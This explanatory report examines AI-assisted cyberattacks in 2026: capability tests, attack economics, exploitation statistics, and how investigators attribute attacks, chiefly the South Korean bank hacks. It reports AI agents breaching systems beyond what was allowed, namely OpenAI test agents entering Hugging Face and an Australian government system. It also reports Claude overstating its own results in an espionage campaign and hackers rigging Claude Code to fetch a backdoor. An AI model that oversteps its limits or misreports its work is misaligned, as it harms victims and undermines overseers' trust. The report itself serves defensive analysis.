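Other features of the tests understate what models can do. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the limit. An attacker with more money could let it run past that limit.

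AISI also spent two weeks using several leading models to look for configuration mistakes in a test copy of its own research platform, a real system with defences. The models found several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. So the models can find real weaknesses in a defended environment, but they were working with AISI's engineers and did not have to avoid detection.

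### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

An attacker who finds a flaw still has to write an exploit for it, and the two skills improve at different rates. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence on both because some people had accused Anthropic of exaggerating what Mythos Preview could do.

For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and drew a trend line through the scores of models since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line (90% confidence interval three to thirteen months), meaning that progress at the earlier pace would have produced an equally capable model around November. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some early comparisons rated the two models equal, partly because they used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored too close to the maximum on older tests for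 a difference to show.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 level. This rise could reflect a much better model, more searching, or both. Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, and a large search with an older model might have found many of the same flaws. AISLE, a start-up, says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview.

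The software project curl is a useful test of what Mythos Preview adds, because its maintainers had already searched their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools, but the maintainers considered four false alarms a small number. A model that can write a working exploit can check whether a suspected flaw is real, and Epoch AI thinks most of the practical gain comes from this checking.

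Attackers also benefit from that, since false leads waste time. But the improvement in exploits is probably more dangerous, because the first attacker to turn a published fix into an exploit has the most unprotected victims to choose from.

### What an attack costs

Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full attack uses about 100 million tokens. At July 2026 prices, that would cost $5,000 to $10,000 on Mythos Preview, about a fifth as much on other leading models, and as little as $50 to $100 on the cheapest models.

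These figures depend on several assumptions. The token count matches AISI's limit for one attempt on its simulated network, so it is probably a test ceiling and not a measurement of real attacks. An attacker who starts with a stolen password might need far fewer tokens, and one who faces good defences might need more. The bulletin also applies the same count to every model and gives no success rate for the cheap ones, so a hundred-dollar attempt may have almost no chance of working.

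The price per success is more informative than the price per attempt. If Mythos Preview succeeds three times in ten, as it did on AISI's company network, the attacker pays for about 3.3 attempts per success, or roughly $17,000 to $33,000. A model that costs a hundredth as much per attempt would match that price per success if it succeeded 0.3% of the time. Nobody has published evidence on whether cheap models reach that rate against real companies. In AISI's tests, open-weight models trailed the best models on cyber tasks by six to ten months in 2025, and AISI has since found a smaller gap, which suggests that the cheap models are improving. AISI warns that the narrowing gap does not predict whether open-weight models will match the latest jumps in capability.

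AISI thinks a human expert would need 20 hours to attack the simulated company network, so $5,000 to $10,000 per attempt equals a wage of $250 to $500 an hour. At that price, an experienced gang whose members do the work themselves would save little money. At $50 to $100 per attempt, the equivalent wage is $2.50 to $5 an hour, which no human expert would accept. The large saving therefore comes from the cheap models, whose chance of success is the least certain.

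Some attackers pay nothing for AI models because they use other people's accounts, and the account owners are billed. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a report from the security company VulnCheck (Garrity, 2026), describes intruders who broke into AI software and collected login details, probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude.

### When an attempt pays

A criminal who cares only about money should attempt an attack when the chance of success (*p*) multiplied by the gain (*G*) is greater than the cost (*C*), or equivalently when *p* > *C* ÷ *G*.

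Suppose a successful attack brings in $500,000. If each attempt costs $10,000, the criminal breaks even when 2% of attempts succeed, or one in 50. If each attempt costs $100, the break-even rate falls to 0.02%, or one in 5,000. The table adds the middle price from the BIS bulletin and a much smaller victim.

| Cost of one attempt | Success rate needed for a gain of $500,000 | Success rate needed for a gain of $5,000 |
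|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 2% | Never pays |
| $2,000 | 0.4% | 40% |
| $100 | 0.02% | 2% |

The right-hand column may matter more than the left. Criminals already had good reason to attack a bank that could lose half a million dollars. A dental practice or village savings club that could lose $5,000 was hardly worth an expert's time, but it can become a target when attempts are cheap.

In practice the thresholds would not fall so far, because computing is only one of the costs. An attacker also has to pay for servers and spend time directing the model, as the participants in Yu and colleagues' experiment did every few minutes. If these other costs come to $5,000 per attempt, a hundredfold drop in the price of computing lowers the threshold for the larger gain only from 3% to about 1%. The threshold falls by the full amount only if the model needs almost no supervision, which is one reason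 autonomy matters economically.

Averages also leave out the risk of never succeeding. Someone who makes 5,000 attempts at $100 each, with a success rate of 0.02%, spends $500,000 and has a 37% chance that every attempt fails. There may not be 5,000 firms worth $500,000 each to a thief. The attempts would not be independent either, since a defence that stops a model at one bank will probably stop it at others with the same software. Each attempt also gives someone another chance to notice and call the police.

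### More recorded flaws, and more exploited ones

If AI were making attacks much easier, attackers might be exploiting more software vulnerabilities. Organisations that assign ID numbers to these vulnerabilities recorded more than 100,000 between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for all of 2025, according to VulnCheck figures reported in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026). VulnCheck says that researchers found most of them with AI's help. Garrity found that the number attackers are known to have exploited was equal to about 1.4% of the number recorded in the first half of the year.

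If the total number of flaws doubles and the share that attackers exploit stays at 1.4%, the number they exploit also doubles, for example from 700 out of 50,000 to 1,400 out of 100,000.

The real increase seems to have been smaller, because the share of flaws exploited has fallen. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* counted 884 newly exploited flaws in 2025, about 1.8% of that year's total. If the 1.4% share held for the first 100,000 flaws of 2026, about 1.6 times as many would be exploited as in 2025. Other counts also show exploitation growing more slowly than discovery. Cisco's research unit Talos, using the US government's list of exploited flaws, reported that exploited flaws rose 37% while vulnerability counts doubled (Hinton, 2026). Google's count is much smaller (Greig, 2026).

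| Who counted | Recorded flaws | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck (Garrity) | Up 45% in the first half of 2026 on the previous six months | Up 10% over the same period |
| Cisco Talos (Hinton) | Up 105% in a year | Up 37% |
| Google (Greig) | Monthly total doubled between January and August 2026 | 141 in eight months, against 127 in all of 2025 |

The doubling is mostly due to people looking harder for flaws. Hinton reports that Microsoft used to announce about 100 flaws a month but announced 1,415 in October, of which attackers had exploited one. The percentage of recorded flaws that attackers exploit is also unreliable. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of such data, does not calculate it because more organisations can now issue the official numbers assigned to flaws, which alone raises the number recorded. The flaws that attackers exploit in a given half-year are often old,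 so attackers may still exploit many of those recorded in 2026.

None of these counts shows whether the attackers used AI. A flaw enters the list when someone has evidence that an attacker exploited it, whatever the method. Garrity found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws that researchers had discovered with AI, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for other flaws, but this doesn't show what tools the attackers used. Google thinks attackers may be using models to study published fixes and write exploits for known flaws faster, which would fit its finding that new zero-days did not drive the rise.

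Security companies give very different figures for how quickly attackers exploit newly published flaws. In VulnCheck's data, the median time between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Carrier Management reports that, according to Recorded Future, the average fell from 72 hours to 24. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers research by Rapid7. If 71% of exploitation starts within a week, the median cannot be 80 days, so the companies must be counting different sets of flaws. VulnCheck and Recorded Future both found that attackers had become faster, but VulnCheck also found that the number of flaws exploited within a month of publication had hardly changed since 2024, at roughly 200 per half-year.

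Garrity, of VulnCheck, concludes that the effect of AI has been "real but modest" so far. VulnCheck sells data that help companies pick out the few flaws attackers use, so it gains if most new flaws turn out to be harmless, but it published enough figures for others to check the reasoning.

### New attackers, or faster ones?

One interpretation of this evidence is that AI lets people with little skill carry out many intrusions. The strongest support comes from the South Korean attacks, because CrowdStrike judged that the unskilled attacker could not have carried them out without AI. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, ordinary participants also got deeper into a network when they had a model. On this interpretation, falling prices then allow a few capable beginners to make many attempts.

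VulnCheck's vulnerability statistics are weaker evidence against this view than they seem, because they count each flaw once, however many companies attackers use it against. A beginner who breaks into 40 firms with stolen passwords and flaws already on the list adds nothing to the total, so the data would barely show the main harm this view predicts.

The other reading is that AI mostly speeds up attacks that basic security would have stopped. In Monterrey, a password kept Claude out of the water utility's industrial systems. CERT-In found conventional weaknesses behind the thefts in India, and AISI's warnings apply to weakly defended networks, of which there are many. *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated* (Sultan, 2026) reports that organisations have also become slower at repairing flaws that attackers are known to use. A company that leaves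 such a flaw open for months would probably have suffered a break-in eventually, even without AI.

Supporters of this view can also point out that much of what AI gives beginners is useless. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and analyses by mid-August, nearly as many as in all of 2025. AI had raised the volume, but fakes were common, and VulnCheck most often rejected entries because they contained no exploit at all. A beginner may lose days on a fake that an expert would quickly spot.

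The second reading is right about the victims, but it underestimates what changes when attempts take little human time. Many firms with poor security escaped harm for years because nobody skilled enough had the time to try them. A model that can try hundreds of them in a week removes that protection. This is uplift in scale, even if every break-in uses an old method. The evidence for it is stronger than the evidence for uplift in skill, which rests mainly on one company's judgment of one attacker and on an experiment with 40 people in which the best performer had no model.

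The two readings imply different suspects and victims. If AI creates new attackers, police are likely to start arresting people with no hacking history or technical training, and small organisations are likely to make up a growing share of victims. If it mostly helps existing criminals, the suspects will resemble the people police already arrest, and firms that fix known flaws promptly are likely to suffer few of the additional break-ins.

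## How can investigators tell that AI was used, and which model it was?

A stolen customer list looks the same whether a person or an AI agent copied it, so the victim's systems often hold no clear sign of AI. Better evidence usually comes from the attacker's servers or from the company that runs the model. The table ranks the main kinds of evidence from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
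|---|---|---|
| The attacker's session records | What the attacker asked for, how the model replied and which commands it ran | They may be incomplete, and the model may have reported successes it never had |
| Provider records | Which model answered, when, and for which account | The account may be stolen or belong to a reseller, and the records cover only one company's models |
| Traces of a known tool | That someone probably ran the tool | Many people may have copies, and the tool may work with several models |
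| The style of recovered code | That a model probably wrote some of it | People can write in the same style |
| Speed or pattern of activity | That software did much of the work | The software may not have included a language model |

### Strengths and weaknesses of the evidence

Session records are the best evidence because investigators can compare them with what happened to the victim. If an attacker's log contains a command to copy a database at 10:02, the bank's server should show a large transfer at about that time. Models sometimes overstate their results, as Claude did in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, so a transcript in which a model reports access to a server does not by itself prove a break-in.

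CrowdStrike identified the AI models used by four hacking groups by examining AI servers the groups had left open to the internet, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which relays a WIRED article. The groups attacked health care organisations, governments and others between May and August. They mostly used versions of Claude, though more careful groups may prefer other models.

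A provider can often name the exact model, but outsiders seldom can. Anthropic reported that the misuse it described from December 2025 to August 2026 involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. It said none of the cyber cases involved the more capable Fable or Mythos-class models, though outsiders cannot check this.

Provider records can also point to an innocent person. In August 2026, Anthropic began locking users out of their accounts after malware had stolen their login sessions, according to *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (Zorz, 2026). An attacker who used one of those sessions would appear in the records as the account's owner.

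Traces of a tool are weaker evidence because they rarely identify the model. ARTEX has no model of its own and connects to outside ones such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports that a group it calls Vapor Panda also ran ARTEX, using DeepSeek and a second commercial model. The developer stopped publishing ARTEX in October, but modified versions in English and Korean remained available, so the traces became no easier to interpret.

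An AI tool found on a victim's computer may be the victim's own. Google found that suspected North Korean hackers had changed the settings of Claude Code in their victims' software projects so that it downloaded a backdoor, according to Bureau of AI's *Suspected North Korean hackers rigged victims' Anthropic Claude Code*. The victims were cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe. An investigator who found Claude Code in such an attack could wrongly conclude that a model had planned it. Google thought the group had used AI, but to deceive people and gain its first access.

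Recovered code can contain signs that a model wrote it, but these usually don't identify the model. Check Point Research found signs that the hacking group Konni had written a backdoor with AI's help, according to ThaiCERT's *Konni Hacker Group Escalates Attacks, Uses AI to Develop Malware Targeting Developers* (2026). The code was well structured and easy to adapt, but careful programmers also write code like that. Google relied partly on style when it judged that a model had helped with a zero-day exploit, and it did not name the model. Code written by a model can later run without one, so finding it on a bank's computers does not show that the attackers used AI during the break-in itself.

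Speed is the weakest evidence of AI use, because ordinary scanning programs can send thousands of requests a minute. How an intruder responds to failure is more informative. Suppose a server rejects a command, and seconds later the intruder sends a new version that deals with the specific error. If this continues all night with many different errors, an AI agent is a more likely explanation than a fixed script or one person.

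### What CrowdStrike found in the South Korean case

The traces of ARTEX that emerged in early October included a web page on a server used in the attacks, whose title contained a Chinese phrase associated with the tool. The title suggested that someone had installed ARTEX on the server, but it did not show that the software was used to break into a bank or which model it ran on. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026), which summarises reporting by BleepingComputer, notes that Shinhan Bank and the financial authorities had not confirmed at that time that ARTEX was used in the Shinhan breach.

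CrowdStrike published much stronger evidence on 7 October. Coker reports that the server to which CrowdStrike had traced the attacks ran ARTEX and had an open folder containing a Claude Code document. The document contained instructions in Chinese on how a model should carry out penetration tests, and it mentioned a second server, in Hong Kong. CrowdStrike found more open folders on that server, with Claude Code session histories, ARTEX settings and Claude memory files, which store notes for later sessions.

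These files let CrowdStrike identify several models as well as the tools around them:

| Component | Maker | Role in the attacks, according to CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEX | A Chinese security engineer | Found vulnerabilities and helped to break into services |
| DeepSeek V4.1-flash | DeepSeek | Main model behind ARTEX, probably reached through a reseller |
| Claude Code | Anthropic | Client program for further sessions |
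| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu AI | Model in some Claude Code sessions |
| Grok 4.6 | xAI | Model in some Claude Code sessions |

Coker, Lee and Bot Mutiny all give the same models and version numbers, but they all rely on CrowdStrike's report, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm its findings. No other organisation has published its own examination of the servers.

CrowdStrike also had to connect the servers to the banks. The targets in the attacker's records overlapped with those in earlier press reports, and BleepingComputer said this overlap made it possible to link the two with high confidence. Matching individual commands to the banks' own logs would provide stronger evidence. Police secured log records early in the inquiry, but no such comparison is public.

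The session records also contained personal details that may belong to the attacker, though some of them conflict.

### Did Claude itself take part?

Claude Code files on a computer are not enough to establish which model was used, because the program sends the user's text to whichever model service is set in its configuration. Similarly, a computer may contain Outlook's files even though Google's servers handled the mail, because Outlook can display mail from a Gmail account.

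Press reports often blur the distinction between a model and the tool used to run it. Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026), a Reuters report, says the attacker asked Claude where hackers usually sell stolen Korean data. That may be accurate, but if the reporters or CrowdStrike used "Claude" as shorthand for Claude Code, the answer could have come from another company's model.

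CrowdStrike's wording leaves open whether the attacker also used Claude. Bot Mutiny quotes the company as saying that the attacker used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 "for additional Claude Code sessions". The word "additional" suggests that there were other sessions, and Claude is the obvious candidate for those because it is Claude Code's usual model. But Bot Mutiny points out that the report does not state which model ran them. CrowdStrike could probably settle the matter by publishing the model used in each session, if the session histories record it.

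Even a model's name in the attacker's files may be wrong. A reseller could take an order for one model and pass the requests to a cheaper one, and the customer's settings would still show the name of the model they ordered. This is also a reason for caution about DeepSeek. CrowdStrike described both the use of the reseller and the nature of its business only as likely.

Anthropic has not publicly resolved the question. It did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment, according to Claims Journal, and BleepingComputer's article included no response from the company. *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code 'backdoor' risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that Anthropic had said earlier, in July, that it had never authorised people in China to use Claude Code, although the program was popular with developers there. Because of that popularity, finding Claude Code on the server of someone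 who writes prompts in Chinese is weak evidence of whether that person had an Anthropic account.

Which model the attacker used affects what Anthropic could have done. If Claude answered the attacker's requests, Anthropic should have had a chance to detect them, and it may hold records that would help the police. If every session ran on other companies' models, Anthropic's safeguards for Claude never applied, and closing an Anthropic account would not have stopped the attack.

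### What a provider can see, and what it loses

A provider that deals directly with its customers can normally see their account and payment data, their network addresses and the text of each request. It can compare accounts and notice, for example, that three of them were used to send requests about the same bank. It cannot see what happens between requests, so it may not know whether a program its model wrote ever ran.

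When an attacker uses a model through a reseller, the provider sees one large account with requests from many people and may be unable to tell which requests came from the attacker. It can still look for malicious requests, but closing the account also cuts off the reseller's other customers. In the South Korean case, the reseller may hold the most useful payment records. DeepSeek may have none, because it publishes the files of some of its models, which a reseller can run itself.

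When attackers use several AI providers, each company sees only part of the operation. In Latin America, CyberCartel used Claude models to weigh possible attacks and Grok for programs that collected data. Anthropic might have seen a discussion about targets, and xAI a series of data-processing tasks. The two companies would have had to compare records to see the whole operation.

An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computers leaves no records with an AI provider. The South Korean security firm Genians says that the North Korean state-backed group Kimsuky runs models offline, according to The Block's *North Korea's Kimsuky integrates AI into cyberattacks targeting crypto and finance* (2026). No AI company could check this claim against its own data, so the evidence has to come from the group's servers, its programs or someone who knows its work.

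Some legitimate customers also leave few records, because Anthropic has agreed not to keep their data. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the company now offers a system that combines this arrangement with automated monitoring for misuse. The monitoring may catch an attacker who has taken over a customer's account, but investigators may find no conversations to read months later.

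### How common are AI-assisted attacks?

Figures for how often attackers use AI are much less reliable than the evidence in the best individual cases. The Russian security company Spikatel found AI tools in about 16% of attacks on the financial sector between January and April 2026, according to www1.ru's *AI Goes Dark Side*. The article does not explain how Spikatel identified the tools, how many attacks it counted or what it counted as an attack.

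The article's examples include phishing messages and faked voices. If Spikatel counted these, much of its 16% may be attempts to deceive customers rather than intrusions into a bank's systems. Such attempts are numerous, so including them could change the percentage a lot.

In the same article, the security firm F6 says it now records attempts to automate attacks with AI every day, while Sergey Zorin of Tsifra Bank says such incidents are not yet widespread. Both can be right, because a firm that watches thousands of attacks a day would see AI daily even if its use were rare. F6 and Spikatel also have a commercial reason to stress new threats.

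Spikatel's figures suggest that AI does not explain the whole recent increase. Spikatel reports that attacks rose by 28% compared with the same months of 2025. For every 100 attacks in 2025, there were therefore 128 in 2026, of which about 20 involved AI and 108 did not. Even if nobody had used AI in 2025, attacks without it would have risen by about 8%, unless Spikatel missed many AI-assisted attacks.

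It could well have missed many, or counted too many. Two invented examples show how far apart the true numbers could be:

- AI plays a part in 10 of 100 attacks. Investigators recognise seven of them, but also wrongly see AI in nine of the other 90. They report 16%, and most of the cases they have labelled as AI are mistakes.
- AI plays a part in 64 of 100 attacks. Investigators recognise only a quarter of them and make no false identifications. They also report 16%.

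Investigators are likely to under-count AI use when they see only the victim's side of an attack. Asking a chatbot to explain a stolen manual, or using a model to choose which bank to attack, leaves no trace on the bank's computers. Small companies may never pay for an investigation that would find subtler signs. Analysts are likely to over-count when they treat tidy code or fast scanning as proof of AI use, or when they put an attack with one AI-written email in the same category as an intrusion that AI agents ran for days.

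Headlines can also attribute a rise in cyberattacks to AI when the figure cited does not measure AI use. OECD's *Generative AI Drives Surge in Cyberattacks in South Korea* (2026), a machine-written summary of a news article, gives a 19.5% rise in cyber incidents in the first half of the year. That figure covers incidents of all kinds, including floods of traffic that knock websites offline, which criminals were causing long before language models existed. The summary says attackers used AI to automate their work, but does not give the number of incidents in which anyone found AI use.

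A more useful count would separate cases with session or provider records from those in which investigators only suspect AI. It would also include what the model did in each case and the number of cases investigators could not classify. No one has published such a breakdown for the 40 intrusions that South Korean financial firms had reported by early November.

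## How can investigators tell who was behind an AI-assisted attack?

Investigators can often reconstruct an attack in detail without finding out who carried it out. South Korean financial firms reported 18 hacking attacks of suspected overseas origin between the start of 2024 and 8 October 2026, and the attackers are known in only two. These figures come from a lawmaker's report on Financial Supervisory Service data, cited in The Korea Times' *Attackers unidentified in most hacking attacks on financial firms* (2026). In both cases the attackers were ransomware groups, which block a victim's systems and demand payment. Such groups usually announce themselves to get paid, so identifying them may have taken little investigation, and the people in them were not named.

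### From a machine to a government

Attribution can mean identifying a machine, an online persona, a person, a group or a sponsoring state. Each needs its own evidence, and investigators often identify only the machine.

| Level | What investigators want to know | Useful evidence | South Korean bank attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Which computers the attack came from | Victims' logs, server files | Several servers, including one in Hong Kong |
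| Online persona | Which username or account the attacker used | Session records, chat accounts | A Telegram username that probably belongs to the attacker |
| Person | Who gave the commands | Payment records, seized devices | Nobody officially identified |
| Group | Whom that person worked with | Messages, shared money | No known group; police considered both an individual and a group |
| Sponsoring state | Whether a government ordered or paid for the attack | Intelligence sources, choice of targets | No public evidence of one |

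Tracing an attack from a machine to a person is hard because attackers rarely connect to a victim directly. By 8 October, police had found 28 IP addresses connected with the South Korean attacks, and the attacker had used most of them to hide, according to Lee. The security company S2W found that the attackers alternated between rented servers abroad and commercial proxies, which relay traffic so that it seems to come from elsewhere. 파이낸셜뉴스's *금융권 해킹 연루 AI 도구, 수백 대 서버서 포착* (2026) reports that many of the addresses had almost no earlier record of malicious activity.

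A rented server can still lead investigators to a person, because the hosting company may know who paid for it and where the customer logged in from. One server that S2W examined had been running since early September, weeks before the first known breach, so the hosting company may have several weeks of such records.

The attacker's motive can also mislead investigators about whether a state was involved. An attacker who wants money is usually an ordinary criminal, but some governments steal money too. CrowdStrike's *LABYRINTH CHOLLIMA Evolves into Three Adversaries* describes two North Korean groups that target cryptocurrency businesses. Espionage suggests a state more strongly, though private hackers also steal secrets to sell. Anthropic attributed the GTG-1002 espionage campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

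### What "moderate confidence" means

Intelligence agencies and security companies usually describe their confidence in a judgment as low, moderate or high. For US intelligence agencies, high confidence means the judgment rests on good information, often from several sources. Moderate confidence means the information is credible and plausible but not good enough, or not corroborated enough, to support high confidence. Low confidence means the information is fragmentary or doubtful. These terms describe the evidence, while a word such as "likely" describes the probability that the judgment is true. For example, a weather forecaster with one old thermometer might say that frost is likely but have low confidence in that forecast.

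CrowdStrike judged with moderate confidence that the attacker in the South Korean case was likely a Chinese speaker and financially motivated, Claims Journal reports. It based this on the attacker's use of the Chinese-made ARTEX and of prompts in Chinese. Both clues concern language, so the attacker's questions about where to sell the data are better evidence of motive.

An attacker who speaks Chinese is not necessarily Chinese or living in China, but press reports have sometimes conflated the three. The headline of Coker's article refers to a "Chinese Hacker", although the article describes the attacker as "suspected China-based".

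#### Why a criminal charge needs more

A bank can act on a moderate-confidence judgment at little risk, because if it blocks a harmless server by mistake, it can unblock it the next day. But a prosecutor has to prove that a particular person committed a particular offence, generally beyond reasonable doubt, and the defence can challenge the evidence.

In court, a defence lawyer could ask how CrowdStrike copied the files, whether anyone had altered them, and who else had access to the server. Because the attacker had left the folders open to the internet, prosecutors would have to show that a stranger could not have changed their contents. An intelligence analyst can accept some doubt on these points and can also use secret sources that would never appear in court.

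Police have made more progress in another South Korean case. In October 2026, Seoul police said they were investigating seven people suspected of stealing 8.2 million pieces of personal data and other records from more than 90 hospitals, private academies and businesses. According to The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026), police suspect that the group used AI tools against 60 of these organisations. Police detained the alleged ringleader, who had learned hacking while carrying out mock attacks for a security company, and referred the case to prosecutors on 23 October. The accusations have not been tested in court.

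The group had demanded a total of 360 million won (about $272,000) from 38 of its victims. Extortion may have made the investigation easier, because a criminal who demands money has to contact the victim and arrange to receive it. The police could also detain the main suspect. They may never be able to do this in the bank case if the attacker is a Chinese citizen in China, because Chinese law forbids extraditing the country's own citizens.

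### Clues that AI weakens, and clues it adds

Investigators have long used language mistakes as evidence of where attackers come from. A message to a South Korean bank employee might contain a North Korean expression or an awkward translation. AI models remove many of these mistakes. The security company Genians found that bait documents from the North Korean group Kimsuky, probably written with generative AI, had natural language and a polished structure similar to real business documents.

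Programmers also have habits, such as how they name things or handle errors, that can link two malicious programs to the same author. If a model writes both programs, the habits may be the model's. Investigators could then wrongly link programs from strangers who used the same model, or fail to link programs from one person who switched models.

Analysts sometimes infer an attacker's time zone from when the activity starts and stops. This can also mislead them, because an AI agent can work while its owner sleeps.

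Attackers who use AI models may leave a written record of their plans, which earlier attackers seldom did, because even someone working alone has to tell an agent what to do. Session histories can show what the attacker wanted, what they did not understand and which language they wrote in. People also use the same assistant for unrelated tasks, and a request for help with a job application or a train journey can reveal far more about who they are than the attack itself.

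Provider records are particularly useful for linking a persona to a person, because someone usually has to pay for a subscription, and the payment can help identify them even if the username is invented. Police still have to check that the customer and the attacker are the same person.

An attacker who expects investigators to find an AI session can plant false clues in it. A model can translate prompts into Chinese or Russian in seconds. A ready-made document of instructions, such as the Chinese one in CrowdStrike's evidence, may have come from someone else. Weeks of conversations whose commands match the victims' logs would be harder to fake.

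### Why a shared tool is weak evidence

A clue points to a suspect only if it would be less likely to appear had someone else carried out the attack. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how much this matters. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

Suppose investigators think there is a 50% chance that a certain gang broke into a bank. They then find a program that the gang leaves behind in 90% of its attacks and that appears in only 10% of attacks by others. The probability that the gang was responsible becomes:

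(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9, or 90%

Now suppose the gang's program is free to download, and appears in 60% of attacks by others. The calculation becomes:

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6, or 60%

The gang uses the program just as often as before, but finding it now raises the probability that the gang was behind the attack by only 10 percentage points instead of 40. The starting probability also matters, especially when there are many possible suspects.

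| Probability before finding the program | After, if others rarely use it | After, if anyone can use it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 60% |
| 10% | 50% | 14% |
| 1% | 8% | 1.5% |

ARTEX is closer to the right-hand column. S2W saw hundreds of servers worldwide running it, according to 파이낸셜뉴스. *韓 금융사 해킹 악용 정황 'ARTEX'는 中 AI 보안도구* (정, 2026) reports that in September ARTEX won a contest in China for AI agents that attack and defend computer systems. The win probably attracted more users. Users can also change its models, tools and working methods, so its behaviour may vary between copies or be similar across unrelated attackers.

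Use of the tool is some evidence that the attacker speaks Chinese, because Chinese speakers are more likely to have heard of a new Chinese program and to be comfortable using it. But it barely helps investigators distinguish one Chinese-speaking user from another.

Investigators can also overestimate the evidence by counting one clue twice. Two independent clues, each as strong as the freely available program, would together raise a 50% chance to about 69%. If the second clue is a set of Chinese instructions that many users download with the program, it adds little, and the figure stays close to 60%. ARTEX and the Chinese prompts may overlap in this way, although prompts the attacker personally wrote in Chinese would be separate and better evidence.

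### The suspect in the South Korean case

The most specific clue was a request in a Claude Code session for a security researcher's CV. The request described results from the hacking activity and included a Telegram username, an age, a university and a place in southern China. CrowdStrike thought these details likely belonged to the attacker but said the available information could not definitively identify anyone, according to The Straits Times' *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (2026).

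Lee reports that the user first entered a date of birth that would make the person 19 in 2026, but later gave an age of 26. A 19-year-old might add seven years to seem more experienced to an employer. The user might equally have mixed up two people's details, invented a persona, or written the CV for someone else. The police would look for different people depending on which explanation is right.

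The Telegram username is more useful because CrowdStrike also found it in other activity, including research into vulnerabilities in a marketplace for digital collectibles and a suspected attack on a Chinese payment platform. This suggests that the persona existed before anyone had a reason to invent it for the bank attacks. The evidence linking the attacks to this persona is therefore fairly good, but the evidence linking them to a particular person is much weaker, because several people can share a username and one person can pretend to be another.

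According to Claims Journal, a man who answered a call to a phone number in CrowdStrike's report told Reuters that he knew nothing about the matter. His denial is weak evidence either way, because an innocent stranger and a guilty hacker would both probably say this to a journalist. But the call does show the risk of publishing such details before police have checked them. Stanciuc (2026), in *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*, notes that South Korean authorities had not identified anyone and that the suspect had been neither named nor charged.

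China's foreign ministry said it was not familiar with the case and that China opposed and combated hacking. The ministry did not admit anything or rebut any particular evidence, and CrowdStrike had not accused the Chinese government. Cooperation from Chinese police would help investigators more than the statement, because the police could check the phone number, the university's records and any payments in China.

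CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers cited the attacks as an example of AI letting "one human" target many organisations quickly. 서울신문 reports that South Korean police, who had not ruled out that a group was responsible, began checking the clues to the attacker's identity in CrowdStrike's analysis and promised on 23 October to pursue the suspect to the end. By early December, officials had not publicly confirmed or rejected CrowdStrike's profile.

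### What a name such as Crafty Falcon means

Security agencies and companies name sets of attacks that seem to belong together, so that defenders can share information about them without knowing who is responsible. CERT-In's use of the name "Crafty Falcon" for the attackers in India means that it sees a pattern in their methods, tools or servers. The people behind the pattern could be one gang, several gangs that buy from the same supplier, or a few members of a larger organisation.

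A name can make attackers sound better known than they are. The Hacker News calls Crafty Falcon a "threat group", but CERT-In does not name any member or say where the group is based in its reported statements.

Analysts also revise these groupings. CrowdStrike used to track the North Korean group Labyrinth Chollima as one adversary but now divides its activity among three. Two concentrate on cryptocurrency and the third on espionage against industrial, logistics and defence companies. All three still share tools and servers, which CrowdStrike takes as evidence of central coordination. If analysts can reasonably attribute the same attacks to either one group or three, they cannot rely on shared tools alone to tell groups apart.

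CrowdStrike's names for groups reflect its judgment about their sponsorship or origin. It uses "Chollima" for North Korean groups and "Panda" for Chinese ones. It did not give the South Korean bank attacker such a name.

### Intrusions with no criminal behind them

In several intrusions in 2026, the attacker was an AI agent that its developer was testing. Nobody at these companies had chosen the victims or meant to break the law. The companies identified their agents from test records, with a certainty that criminal investigators rarely reach.

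OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion in July, but the public did not learn until September that another OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government system in June. Claims Journal describes the system as a health statistics portal, while Smalley describes it as a Medicare database with personal data on most of the country's citizens. Smalley's description sounds far more serious, but access to a database does not mean the agent read or copied everything in it.

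OpenAI told the Australian authorities about the intrusion several weeks after it happened, in an email to a generic public address. Officials criticised both the delay and the method. A message to a general inbox may go unread for days, and an employee could easily mistake it for a scam. OpenAI's chief strategy officer apologised to the Australian parliament on 6 October, Smalley reports. The company now requires quick notification of organisations that its agents breach, and cited a recent case in which it did this within 48 hours of a suspected breach.

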